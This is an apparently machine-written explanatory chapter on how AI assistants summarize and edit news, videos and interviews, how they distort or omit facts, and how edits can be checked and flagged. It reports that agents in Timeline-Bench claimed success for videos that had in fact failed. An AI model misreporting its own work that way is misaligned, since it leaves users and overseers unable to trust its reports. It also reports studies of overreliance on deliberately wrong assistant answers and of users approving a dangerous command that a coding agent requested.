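A social worker who read only Mrs Smith's summary couldn't notice the pattern, even if every sentence were accurate. A developer can find it as Rickman did, by changing a detail that shouldn't matter and comparing the two summaries.

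### News alerts and answers

In late 2024 Apple began using AI to condense notifications on its phones. One summary of BBC News alerts falsely said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Another, of New York Times alerts, said "Netanyahu arrested" when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. In January 2025, a summary named the darts player Luke Littler as world champion before he had played the final.

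Apple's summaries appeared under the news organizations' names, so each mistake was attributed to an organization that hadn't made it. The BBC complained that Apple was damaging trust in the BBC's journalism. Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025 and later brought them back as an option with a warning that they might change a headline's meaning.

News alerts are risky to condense because an editor has already removed everything that seemed unnecessary. In "court issues warrant for Netanyahu's arrest", almost every word matters. Software that has only the alert cannot check the article for missing context. An assistant should leave an alert unchanged if it already fits on the screen.

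Answering questions about the news is harder for assistants because they have to find articles before summarizing them. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a test by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

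The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Problems with sources were the most common, appearing in 31% of answers, such as when an assistant attributed a false claim to a broadcaster that had never made it. The Sofia Globe's *Study* reports major accuracy problems in 20% of answers.

The EBU and BBC reported significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the other three assistants. The overall rate of 31% therefore doesn't describe any one assistant well. If each assistant supplied the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 17%.

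The share of answers to BBC-related questions with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37%, according to ASIS International. These figures combine mistakes in finding articles with mistakes in summarizing them, so they don't measure how well an assistant summarizes a document that the user supplies.

### The missing collision

A model has to work out what happened in a silent video before it can summarize it. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested this in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* with two 25-second animations of a road accident. In both, a red car turns right at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who falls, gets up and meets the driver. The main difference is that one junction has a stop sign and the other a yield sign.

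The researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to summarize each animation five times, for a total of 20 summaries. They asked for at least 300 words of neutral, factual description without speculation. Nineteen of the 20 summaries did not mention the car hitting the pedestrian.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that every summary had between 7 and 21 mistakes. It also reports that 13 summaries got a critical detail wrong and 12 added something that was not in the video, such as another vehicle. According to one summary, the pedestrian stayed out of the road. ScholarPeer's *A Misleading AI Summary Can Warp What You Remember* (2026) reports that the summaries left out an average of 51.6% of the 19 central details the researchers had listed in advance.

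The models had enough space to mention the collision, since "A car turning right hit a pedestrian, who got up and met the driver" takes only 14 words. An insurer who read 300 words about a car at a junction that didn't mention a collision would reasonably assume there hadn't been one. Still, 20 summaries of two very similar animations aren't enough to establish how often these models fail on other videos, let alone how often newer models do.

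Hoeben-Kuil, van Dijck and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?*, used a more varied collection, 120 YouTube clips of housing defects, damaged property, faulty products and traffic accidents. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two or three sentences about each clip for use in a legal form or insurance claim. Two people rated each summary, and a single annotator settled their disagreements.

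| Rating | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| Included every legally relevant event | 64.2% |
| Contained no factual errors | 55.0% |
| High overall quality | 37.5% |
| Medium overall quality | 34.2% |
| Low overall quality, with the event badly misrepresented | 28.3% |

The raters often disagreed, especially about whether a summary was complete, because lawyers can differ over which facts are relevant. This disagreement makes the percentages less exact.

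Traffic clips had by far the worst results. Gemini sampled one picture per second, and a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres between pictures, so the sample can easily miss the moment of impact. Sparse sampling may also have contributed to the missing collisions in Sim and colleagues' test, although pictures from before and after the impact should have contained some clues.

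Clips with a voice-over produced better summaries, but Gemini sometimes stated the narrator's claims as fact when the footage did not support them. For example, a tenant might film a damp wall and say that the landlord ignored six letters. The video shows the damp but not the letters, so a faithful summary would read, "The tenant says the landlord ignored six letters."

Even a video made for entertainment can require more context than its pictures provide. In November 2025, Amazon introduced AI-generated video recaps on Prime Video. The recap of the first season of *Fallout* placed some flashbacks in 1950s America. The clothes and furniture fit that period, but the series takes place in an alternative history, and the scenes are set in 2077. The model probably relied on general knowledge of how the 1950s looked, which was a reasonable way to date the scenes from the pictures alone. Amazon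 withdrew the recaps in December after viewers pointed out mistakes.

### When witnesses read a wrong summary

Sim and colleagues tested whether people who saw an event are well placed to correct a summary of it, using a version of a 1978 experiment by the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns. Loftus and her colleagues showed people slides of a car accident and then gave some of them false information about the road sign. Those people were later worse at recognizing what they had seen.

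In the new experiment, adults in the United States watched one of the two animations. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary and answered 12 two-choice questions about the video. Khusainov reports in Medical Insider (2026) that 360 people started, 331 finished both parts, and 328 remained after attention checks.

The researchers edited a ChatGPT summary into two versions, one naming the correct sign and the other naming the wrong one. Of those who read the correct version, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read the wrong version. The odds of a correct answer were about 6.3 times as high after the accurate summary.

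People hadn't simply forgotten the video. On the other 11 questions, they gave the right answer 91.4% of the time on average.

Telling people that AI had written the summary did not protect them from being misled. Among those who read the misleading version, 46.3% of people told that AI had written it chose the right sign, compared with 43.4% of those who thought a professional transcriber had, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers also did not find that people's trust in AI affected the result.

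The accurate summary reminded people of the right answer, which may explain part of the gap between 83.6% and 44.8%, so the whole gap should not be attributed to a bad summary damaging memory. The researchers also inserted the error themselves. The experiment shows that a plausible false detail can mislead a witness, but it does not show that a witness would accept a summary that left out the collision. Someone who saw a pedestrian knocked over might well notice the omission.

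Psychologists have also long disagreed about what happens in such experiments. Some people may lose the original memory, while others may never have noticed the sign and so rely on the text. Either would be a problem if users are supposed to catch the assistant's mistakes.

*AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (Princeton Engineering, 2026) reports that models failed to identify basic details, such as whether an officer had drawn a gun, in one case out of four. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) cites studies in which AI drafts saved officers no time and could introduce errors into reports even when officers reviewed the drafts.

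As a precaution, witnesses can write down what they remember before they read any summary. They can then compare the two accounts and check the recording where the accounts differ. An assistant could ask for a witness's own account before giving them a summary of the incident.

### What readers gain

Many people who read a summary would otherwise read nothing. Rickman notes that care records often span decades and that people have come to avoidable harm because staff did not know important details in them. A summary that a social worker has time to read can prevent some of that harm, even if it is less complete than the file.

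Summaries also help people learn. In experiments, people learned about historical events from AI-written summaries whether or not they knew AI had written them. They learned from politically slanted summaries too. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who read a summary recalled more than people who read the full text, and better applied what they had learned to related subjects.

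These benefits don't contradict the evidence about framing. A reader can learn the correct date of a strike from a slanted account and also come away with an unfair opinion of the strikers. A quiz about dates would not detect that opinion, so better recall is not evidence that a summary is faithful.

Imperfect summaries can be useful as drafts. Hoeben-Kuil and colleagues rated 71.7% of their summaries as medium or high quality and suggested that they could help people who find it hard to describe a legal problem. Their usefulness depends on someone correcting the draft, preferably with the video open.

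### A procedure for summarizing

Most of these errors are easier to prevent while writing than to find afterwards. The following steps keep each claim attached to its speaker and its limits:

1. Write down who will read the summary and what they will use it for. If the user hasn't said and the answer would change what to include, ask.
2. List the source's main claims before writing any sentences. For each one, record who made it, any conditions, whom and what period it covers, how certain the speaker was, and where it appears. For a video, start with the main event, and look at extra frames wherever something happens quickly.
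3. Choose the claims that the reader needs. Then look for anything left out that would change how the reader understands them.
4. Write the summary from this list. Use quotation marks only for exact words, and report the results of a study in the past tense.
5. Compare each sentence with the list. Restore missing conditions, names and limits, and delete anything that isn't in the source.
6. Read the whole summary as its intended reader would. Write down the main conclusion, and check that the full source supports it.

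The fifth step can make a summary longer. If the summary then exceeds its length limit, the assistant should remove a whole claim rather than the conditions from several, because two accurate findings are more useful to a reader than four exaggerated ones.

Suppose an editor wants a one-sentence summary of the councillor's 12-minute interview for people who use the clinic. An assistant that skips the procedure might write, "The council will close the clinic because it has no choice." An assistant that follows it would first make this list:

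| Claim | Speaker | Conditions and limits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will vote to close the clinic | The councillor | Only if the county pays for a new one | 2:10 |
| Will vote against closing it | The councillor | If the county doesn't pay | 2:10 |
| "We have no choice" | The councillor | About the library | 8:40 |

The list shows three mistakes in the draft. The draft turns one person's vote into a decision by the whole council, omits the condition, and presents a remark about the library as the reason for closing the clinic. The corrected sentence would be, "One town councillor will vote to close the clinic if the county pays for a new one, and against closing it otherwise."

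For a phone alert, the assistant could shorten this to "Councillor's clinic vote depends on county money", which is vague but faithful.

But a patient deciding whether to register elsewhere wants to know whether the clinic will close. The assistant can't tell that from one councillor's position, and it shouldn't guess. If the interview doesn't cover the rest of the council, the assistant can add, "The councillor did not say how the others would vote."

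## Checking an edit against its source

An assistant may be wrong to think its edit succeeded. In Timeline-Bench, agents claimed success for nearly all of the videos that failed. An assistant therefore needs to compare the finished edit with the source. It can check whether the source supports each claim in the edit (the forward check) and whether anything left out would change how the remaining material reads (the reverse check).

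### The forward check

The assistant first splits the edit into separate claims, because one claim in a summary can be wrong even if the rest are right. Each claim has to make sense by itself, so "They will vote against it otherwise" becomes "The councillor will vote against closing the clinic if the county does not pay for a new one." The assistant works from a transcript of a clip or a written description of a crop, so the check can't cover a tone of voice or a gesture that the text leaves out.

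An entailment checker then reads the source and one claim, and decides whether the claim follows from the source. The instructions in *ThinknCheck* (2026) are typical. The model must use only facts in the document, explain its reasoning briefly and end with YES or NO. A NO could mean that the source contradicts the claim or doesn't address it. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) separates these cases by labelling each sentence of a news summary as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. GPT-5.5 did the splitting and the labelling. A human annotator accepted 204 of 206 split sentences, and the model's labels matched human labels for 94% of 880 sentences.

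A question-answering checker automatically writes questions from each claim and compares the source's answers with the edit's. For the bad summary "The council will close the clinic because it has no choice", it might ask whose position this is and whether it depends on anything. The answers are "the council's" and "no" in the summary, but "one councillor's" and "yes, on county money" in the interview. These mismatches show the editor what to fix, which a bare NO does not. But if the checker writes its questions only from the edit, they may miss a condition that the edit leaves out.

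### How often checkers are right

Checking is still necessary with the newest models. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard for document summarization, on which the newest models from four leading developers had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a lower rate than all of them.

The main public test of checkers, LLM-AggreFact, contains 29,320 claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of two rates:

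> balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught) / 2

Hobbs and Hinson's system, GauntletScore, breaks each claim into parts and asks two or three AI models questions about them with fixed answers. It counts evidence against a claim only if two models agree. In November 2026 it scored 79.5%, level with the best single model on the leaderboard. A checker that accepted every claim would score 50%, however rare the unsupported claims were. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the system, but they released its verdicts so that others can recompute the score.

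On average, GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. At those rates, if a summary made 20 claims and one was unsupported, the checker would wrongly flag three or four of the 19 supported claims and would probably flag the unsupported one. An editor would have to look up about four claims to find one error, which is tolerable for a published article but tedious for a hundred phone alerts.

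The rates also depend heavily on the material. On summaries of full-length news articles, where usually only one detail was wrong, even the best checker, GauntletScore, caught only 33 of 57 unsupported claims. One of its component models caught 21 when given each whole summary at once, and much of GauntletScore's improvement over that came from checking the summary one sentence at a time. Its balanced accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 70.1% for the next best system, a 2025 checker called FactCG.

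### What the forward check lets through

The councillor's clip contains only the words "I will vote to close the clinic." If the assistant writes the claim as "The councillor said, 'I will vote to close the clinic'", the clip passes the check because the source recording contains those words.

The assistant can do better by writing down the position the clip conveys: "The councillor will vote to close the clinic." A careful checker should reject this, since in the source the councillor will vote that way only if the county pays. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a rubric for judging search assistants that counts dropping a source's condition as overclaiming.

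Careful wording doesn't help when every claim in a summary is true but an important one is missing. The clinic summary passes the forward check because its claims about shorter waits and the new booking system are both true, but it omits the manager's doubt about what shortened the waits.

### The reverse check

The reverse check looks at the missing material directly:

1. List everything that the edit removed.
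2. For each removed item, find the kept material it bears on. It may be a condition, a correction, the question that prompted an answer, or the person someone is looking at.
3. Imagine putting the item back. Would an ordinary member of the audience then draw a different conclusion from the kept material?
4. If so, and if the conclusion matters, restore the item and run the check again.

For the councillor's 12-minute interview and the clip that ends at "clinic", the check gives these results:

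| Removed from the interview | Effect of putting it back |
|---|---|
| The reporter's question, "Will you vote to close the clinic?" | None, since the answer repeats it |
| The four-second pause | The councillor sounds less certain |
| "if the county pays for a new one" | The promise becomes conditional |
| "If it does not, I will vote against" | The promise becomes conditional |
| "We have no choice", about the library | None |

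The clip fails the check. Once the assistant restores the condition, the clip no longer needs the second sentence. The last step therefore repeats the check instead of restoring every item that failed the first time.

The check works the same way on the crop without the protesters and on the summary of the clinic's waiting times. It doesn't cover changes in order, so an assistant has to look for those separately at each join.

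Checking a summary against its source is laborious mainly because it takes so many comparisons. A 12-minute interview contains roughly 1,800 words, or about 100 sentences. Comparing each one with every sentence of a ten-sentence summary requires 1,000 comparisons, and a checker that wrongly flagged 2% of them would raise 20 false alarms. An assistant can reduce the number by first collecting the passages on the same subject as each summary sentence, though it may then miss a relevant remark that is worded differently.

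### Models overlook what is missing

Language models are surprisingly bad at the first step of the reverse check. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, then asked what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed code changes. The researchers scored the answers with F1, which falls if a model overlooks a missing item or names one that is still there.

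Gemini 2.5 Flash with extra reasoning did best, averaging 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 69.6%. No model scored above 40% on the software changes. But the three models tested on poems with stray lines added, instead of lines removed, found nearly all the added lines.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the design of these models is responsible, because a language model works by relating pieces of text to one another and a gap contains no text to relate. When the researchers put a placeholder wherever a line had been removed, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation, although a placeholder would also help by showing the models where to look. Models generally did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they may miss an edit that drops a single "if".

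Newer models may well be better at finding what an edit removed, but an assistant that crops or cuts doesn't need a model for this. An ordinary program can compare two texts line by line and list every difference without error. The assistant also selects which seconds of a recording or which part of a picture to keep, so a program can find the rest by subtraction. The model then only has to look at each removed item and judge whether it matters.

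Subtracting a summary from its source doesn't work when the summary uses new words. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using medical notes based on transcripts of consultations. They made flawed copies of accurate notes by removing a fact, such as an allergy, or by adding or altering one. AI judges then read the transcript and scored each note. When a fact had been added or altered, the judges scored the flawed copy below the accurate note 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the judge's design and counting ties as half. When a fact was missing, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

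Asking the judges to look for omissions didn't solve the problem. Judges that gave a yes-or-no verdict on accuracy and completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of the flawless ones. Doctors, unlike the judges, seem to catch omissions about as often as other errors. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only a quarter to a third of each.

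Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note did help. When the list was made without access to the note, this method found 24.6% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the flawless notes. Doing everything in one request found 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, but still missed nearly two-thirds of the omissions. Both versions failed when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another.

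The list alone isn't enough for checking edits. A cruder version extracted about 62 facts from each consultation and flagged 98.7% of the flawless notes, because no real note includes every fact. A short clip leaves out far more than a medical note does. An assistant that treated every omission as an error would reject every edit, so it also has to check which omissions change the meaning of what remains. Fox and colleagues didn't test this, and their detection rates may overstate or understate how well an assistant would do it.

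### Twenty edits in a row

People often ask an assistant for one change after another, and small errors can build up. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) measures this with DELEGATE-52, a test that covers 52 kinds of professional document, including recipes, subtitles, accounts and sheet music.

The researchers used round trips so that they didn't have to write a correct answer for every task. In each round trip, a model makes a change and then, in a fresh session, receives an instruction to undo it, so ten round trips make 20 edits. For example, the model splits a charity's accounts into one file for each type of expense, then merges the files back into a single list in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original document, so any difference is an error.

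A program written for each kind of document scores how much of the original an edit preserves, because AI judges proved a poor substitute. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score, and the tips for 20%. The score drops if 200 grams of butter becomes 800 grams, but not if it becomes 0.2 kilograms.

The three strongest of the 19 models scored as follows:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
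|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |

These models lost an average of 25% by the end, and the average loss across all 19 was 50%. The exception was Python code, which 17 models preserved almost perfectly.

Most round trips did little harm, but a few lost 10 points or more, and these caused at least 80% of the total loss. With GPT 5.4, 14% of runs had such a failure in the first two edits, and 55% had one by the twentieth. A user who carefully checks the first few edits, finds nothing wrong and then stops is likely to miss the serious errors.

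Weak models mostly damaged documents by deleting content, while the Claude 4.6 models mostly altered it, with deletions making up only about a quarter of the loss. An altered document can stay the same length, so a user won't notice the damage by glancing at its size. The forward check is suited to finding alterations, and the reverse check to finding deletions.

Laban and colleagues also let four GPT models read and write files and run code. In principle, this lets a model change one line without rewriting the whole document. The models scored about 6 points lower on average with the tools, and GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. Much of the time, they still rewrote files themselves instead of editing them with code, and they had more text to keep track of.

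This was a basic set of tools. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test and points out that commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking their work as they go. The models tested are also no longer the latest. Scores rose from 14.7% for GPT 4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4 in 16 months, so today's best models probably lose less than 25%.

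Nine image-generating models did much worse in a small additional test on pictures. None scored above 65% after two edits, and the best ended at about 30%. An assistant asked for a crop should therefore copy the pixels from the original file and never have a model redraw the picture.

### Why a round trip can't test a cut

A round trip only works if the change is reversible. After an assistant crops the protesters out of the councillor's photograph, the cropped file contains no trace of them, so a model told to restore the full picture would have to invent a crowd. The restored picture would also differ from the original after a fair crop, such as one that removed some of the sky. Laban and colleagues leave out deletion and other irreversible changes for this reason.

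They get around some irreversible changes by having the model keep notes. When a task shuffles the sections of a report, for example, the model also saves their original order. An editing assistant could likewise save the removed parts of an interview in a second file. But it could then restore the interview perfectly whether the clip ended at "clinic" or included the condition. Both clips would score 100%, because the test would measure only whether the assistant had kept the missing words, not what viewers would believe without them.

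DELEGATE-52 is therefore good evidence about rewriting documents, but little evidence about whether a single cut is faithful. A cut that copies stretches of a recording leaves the words in them intact and can only lose their context.

### Going back to the original

Repeated rewriting can introduce errors even when nobody asks for complicated changes. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), language models translated a text repeatedly, each time starting from the previous output, and the information became distorted. Controlling the temperature and giving stricter instructions reduced the distortion but didn't prevent it.

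Checking each version against the one before it is not enough. Suppose an assistant shortens the councillor's position in stages:

1. "The councillor will vote to close the clinic if the county pays for a new one."
2. "The councillor is ready to close the clinic if the county pays."
3. "The councillor is ready to close the clinic."
4. "The clinic may soon close."

Each line is a plausible shortening of the previous one, and a lenient checker might accept every step, yet the last line has little to do with the interview. Strict entailment would prevent this, because whatever follows from a consequence of the source also follows from the source. But practical checkers test only whether a reader would think a claim most likely true, so small doubts add up over several steps. If each of four steps has an independent 90% chance of being accurate, the chance that all four are accurate is only about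 66% (0.9⁴).

An assistant should therefore make each new version from the original, following all the instructions the user has given so far. That way, the tenth version of a summary has been rewritten once instead of ten times. If the user wants to keep the wording of an earlier version, the assistant can start from that text but should still run both checks against the original.

An assistant should also return to the source when it shortens a clip, and choose the new start and end points in the full recording. Suppose an editor has the 16-second clip of the councillor's full answer and asks for a ten-second one. An assistant that works only from the clip can't see the rest of the interview, where the councillor might have corrected the answer.

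Going back to a long original recording takes time and money, and a new summary may introduce an error that the last one didn't have. The new summary can also erase corrections the user typed in by hand, so the assistant has to treat those corrections as instructions and apply them again. Sometimes the original is unavailable, as when a user uploads a clip that someone else has cut. The assistant can then check its edit only against that clip, and should tell the user so.

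## Deciding when to proceed, warn, ask or decline

When a check finds a possible fault in an edit, the assistant has to decide what to do. Users learn to ignore an assistant that interrupts over every doubt, but without any interruptions they unknowingly publish misleading edits.

### Five responses

Suppose an editor asks for a clip and a photograph of the councillor. The assistant can respond in five ways:

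- *Edit silently.* It cuts the greeting and delivers the clip.
- *Edit and add a short note.* It delivers the clip with a warning that the edit may mislead. Such a warning is called a flag, and it goes to the person who ordered the edit, not to the audience.
- *Offer a safer version.* It delivers the clip that ends at "clinic" alongside one that keeps the condition, and the editor picks.
- *Ask first.* Before cropping the photograph, it asks where the picture will appear.
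- *Decline.* It refuses to make the clip and gives the reason.

The assistant can often repair the edit itself. If the councillor's full answer fits the time limit, the assistant should keep the condition and proceed. It needs to warn, ask or decline when a repair would break an instruction, when it isn't sure there is a fault, or when the user wants the edit as it is.

### What the choice depends on

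The checks give a rough idea of how likely an edit is to mislead. The harm it would do depends on what people might do with the false belief and how many people see the edit. A misleading clip on the evening news may deceive thousands of people, far more than one in the editor's own notes. It also matters whether the edit could misrepresent a real person's position, because the councillor may have to answer for a promise they never made.

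Some edits are easier to undo than others. An editor can restore a missing sentence in a draft in seconds, but nobody can recall a broadcast, and a correction won't reach everyone who saw it.

Finally, the assistant should consider what the user already knows. A reporter who conducted the interview knows about the condition and may have a reason for leaving it out, but an editor who hasn't listened to the recording knows only what the assistant reports.

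### A rule for warning

A simple rule combines these factors:

> warn if p × H > C

Here p is the chance that the edit misleads, H is the harm if it does, and C is the burden of interrupting the user. In the invented examples below, H and C are both measured in points, and C is 1 point for reading a short flag.

| Edit | Chance of misleading | Harm | Chance × harm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
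| Crop the sky out of the councillor's photograph | 1% | 20 | 0.2 | Edit silently |
| Remove the pauses from a cookery demonstration | 30% | 1 | 0.3 | Edit silently |
| End the councillor's clip at "clinic" | 90% | 100 | 90 | Warn |
| Shorten a leaflet about a drug dose | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | Warn |

Only the leaflet needs a warning, even though the cookery clip is 15 times as likely to mislead. An assistant that warned whenever the chance of error passed, say, 10% would warn about the clip but not the leaflet.

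The rule closely resembles one that Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use in *Value of Information* to decide when an assistant should ask a question. Their assistant asks only if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the burden on the user. They tested it on tasks with different stakes, including guessing an animal (worth 1 point) and diagnosing a disease (worth 10). The assistant matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 comparisons.

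Nobody can measure harm to a council's reputation in points, so the rule doesn't help in close cases. But many cases aren't close, including the councillor's clip, which would deserve a flag even if the estimate of harm were ten times too high.

The rule also depends on each flag preventing the harm. If editors act on only one flag in ten, an expected benefit of 5 points falls to 0.5, which is no longer worth the interruption.

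### Whether users notice errors by themselves

Users wouldn't need flags if they caught misleading edits on their own. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with 917 people in the United States and Britain. In each of three rounds, participants answered three questions about short news and history videos, such as which gallery the thieves entered in the 2025 Louvre robbery. Some had only the videos, while others could also question an AI assistant that had processed them. For some of those with the assistant, it was helpful for two rounds and then gave plausible wrong answers in the third.

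In that third round, participants answered roughly half of the questions without watching the relevant part of the video, and got only about 20% of those right. People who had no assistant and skipped the relevant part scored 29 percentage points higher on videos under a minute and about 32 points higher on longer ones. Among participants who did watch it, the bad advice lowered accuracy by only 5 to 9 points. Confidence averaged about 4.5 out of 5 whether or not the assistant was deceiving people. Depending on the group, only 7.9% to 15.8% asked the assistant and then checked its answer against the video.

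Participants chose whether to watch, so those who did may have done better partly because they were more careful. The participants were also paid online workers with little at stake, and they had come to trust the assistant before it began giving deceptive answers. An editor whose name goes on a report has more reason to check. But the wrong answers were sometimes implausible enough to raise suspicion, whereas a clip that stops at "clinic" sounds natural.

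Users are especially likely to miss errors that they can see only by opening the source. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study in which 21 people each reviewed AI advice on three everyday decisions. Six people noticed that one piece of advice broke a requirement listed on the screen, but only one noticed that another contradicted a linked source. The sample was small, but the physicians in the study that Fox and colleagues cite also missed most of the errors in AI-drafted messages. An assistant should therefore assume that a user who hasn't seen the source won't notice what is missing.

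### The cost of false alarms

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 edits, and 50 of them are misleading. Its checker catches 80% of the misleading edits and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950. That gives 40 correct flags and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of the flags are right (40 / 135). If a user takes half a minute to read and dismiss each false flag, they waste about 48 minutes.

These numbers are invented too, but real checkers may do worse. Hobbs and Hinson's GauntletScore wrongly rejected about 18% of supported claims. At that error rate, fewer than one in five flags would be correct.

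The next table changes one number at a time:

| Change | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| The checker catches every misleading edit | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| The checker wrongly flags only 2% of fair edits | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| Only 10 of the 1,000 edits mislead | 8 | 99 | 7% |

Making the checker more sensitive barely helps, because almost all edits are fair and the checker still flags some of them by mistake. The problem is worst for careful users, who request so few misleading edits that nearly every flag they see is wrong.

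The assistant can avoid some of these interruptions by applying the warning rule to the checker's results. An edit that the checker rejects has a 30% chance of misleading, so it is worth flagging only if the harm would be more than about 3.4 times as bad as the interruption. The cookery clip doesn't meet that threshold. Of the 865 edits that the checker passes, 10 are misleading, or about 1.2%. For the drug leaflet, that chance gives an expected harm of about 12 points, so someone should compare the leaflet with its source even if the checker finds nothing.

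### Warning fatigue

Hospital software warns doctors about drug allergies and other risks, often unnecessarily. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that doctors override more than 90% of these alerts in some settings, and that overriding can become a habit that makes them miss the alerts that matter. But an override isn't proof of alert fatigue, because the doctor may have a good clinical reason or may have seen the same alert before, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes.

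Safety engineers usually set alarms to go off at the slightest deviation because they fear missing a real emergency. As *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains, most alarms then turn out to be false, and operators respond more slowly or less often. How many false alarms people will tolerate is hard to say. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports experiments in which people ignored the warning sounds whether or not they were fairly reliable, but some earlier simulator studies found that drivers heeded warnings about equally often at different false-alarm rates.

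Software that asks for permission too often has the same problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that programmers approve 97% of permission requests from the company's coding agent. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. About 17% blocked it when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

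Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the requests with an automatic check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. Still, 13.6% is very low for a command that was meant to look dangerous. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans its agent shows them before it starts work. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to one substantial decision than to a stream of small ones.

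*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible causes of fatigue. People may have too much to process at once, or they may stop responding to an alert they have seen many times. An editing assistant can guard against overload by putting all its doubts about a batch of 40 clips in one list. A doctor quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* similarly wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back. Once the editor has dismissed a flag on a cut, the assistant shouldn't flag that cut again unless something has changed, such as where the clip will appear.

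Warnings may not change what people do, even when people find them helpful. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that marked doubtful answers. In the first week the tool recorded its warnings without showing them, and in the second it displayed them. Users rated 67% of the warnings they assessed as helpful, and 44 of the 45 said the tool made them more aware of potential harms. But they questioned or checked 8.7% of the marked answers in the first week and 10.8% in the second, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

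The tool also showed a green "No issues detected" label under other answers, and one user reported feeling "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". This side effect could be serious for an editing assistant. In the calculation above, the checker passes 10 of the 50 misleading edits, so the assistant shouldn't put a green label on edits that pass.

### Three flags for the same cut

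Suppose the editor insists on a clip of the councillor that ends at "clinic". One possible flag is too weak:

> This clip may lack context.

A generic warning that a clip leaves out context applies to every clip. The editor still has to listen to the interview to learn what is missing and whether it matters, and will stop reading the warning after seeing it a dozen times.

Another is too long:

> This clip leaves out information about when the councillor would support closure, so viewers may get an incomplete impression. That could affect public trust, the councillor's reputation and the quality of debate about local health services. Before publishing, you may want to review the original recording, check your organization's guidelines and add context where appropriate.

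After 82 words, the editor still doesn't know what the condition was. Most of the text is a lecture on editing, which an editor doesn't need and may resent. Following the suggestions would take an hour, although the repair takes seconds.

An adequate flag could read:

> Viewers will hear an unconditional promise, but the councillor's next words were "if the county pays for a new one". Should I add them? The clip would be three seconds longer.

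Two buttons, "Add" and "Keep", appear below the flag, along with a link that plays the interview from 2:10. In 28 words, the flag describes the effect on viewers, supplies the missing words and offers a repair. If it described only the operation, such as "Clip ends at 2:19", the editor would not learn how the cut affects viewers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found this fault in coding agents, which ask users to approve a command without explaining what it will do to their files.

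Quoting the councillor may also work better than describing the omission. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people AI summaries and customer reviews of products. Whichever came first shaped their opinion. Reviews could change an opinion formed from a summary, but summaries couldn't change one formed from reviews. Participants also tended to underestimate how much the summaries had influenced them. An editor who has just played a smooth clip may need to see the original words before doubting it, though a camera review is very different from a political interview.

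### When to ask a question

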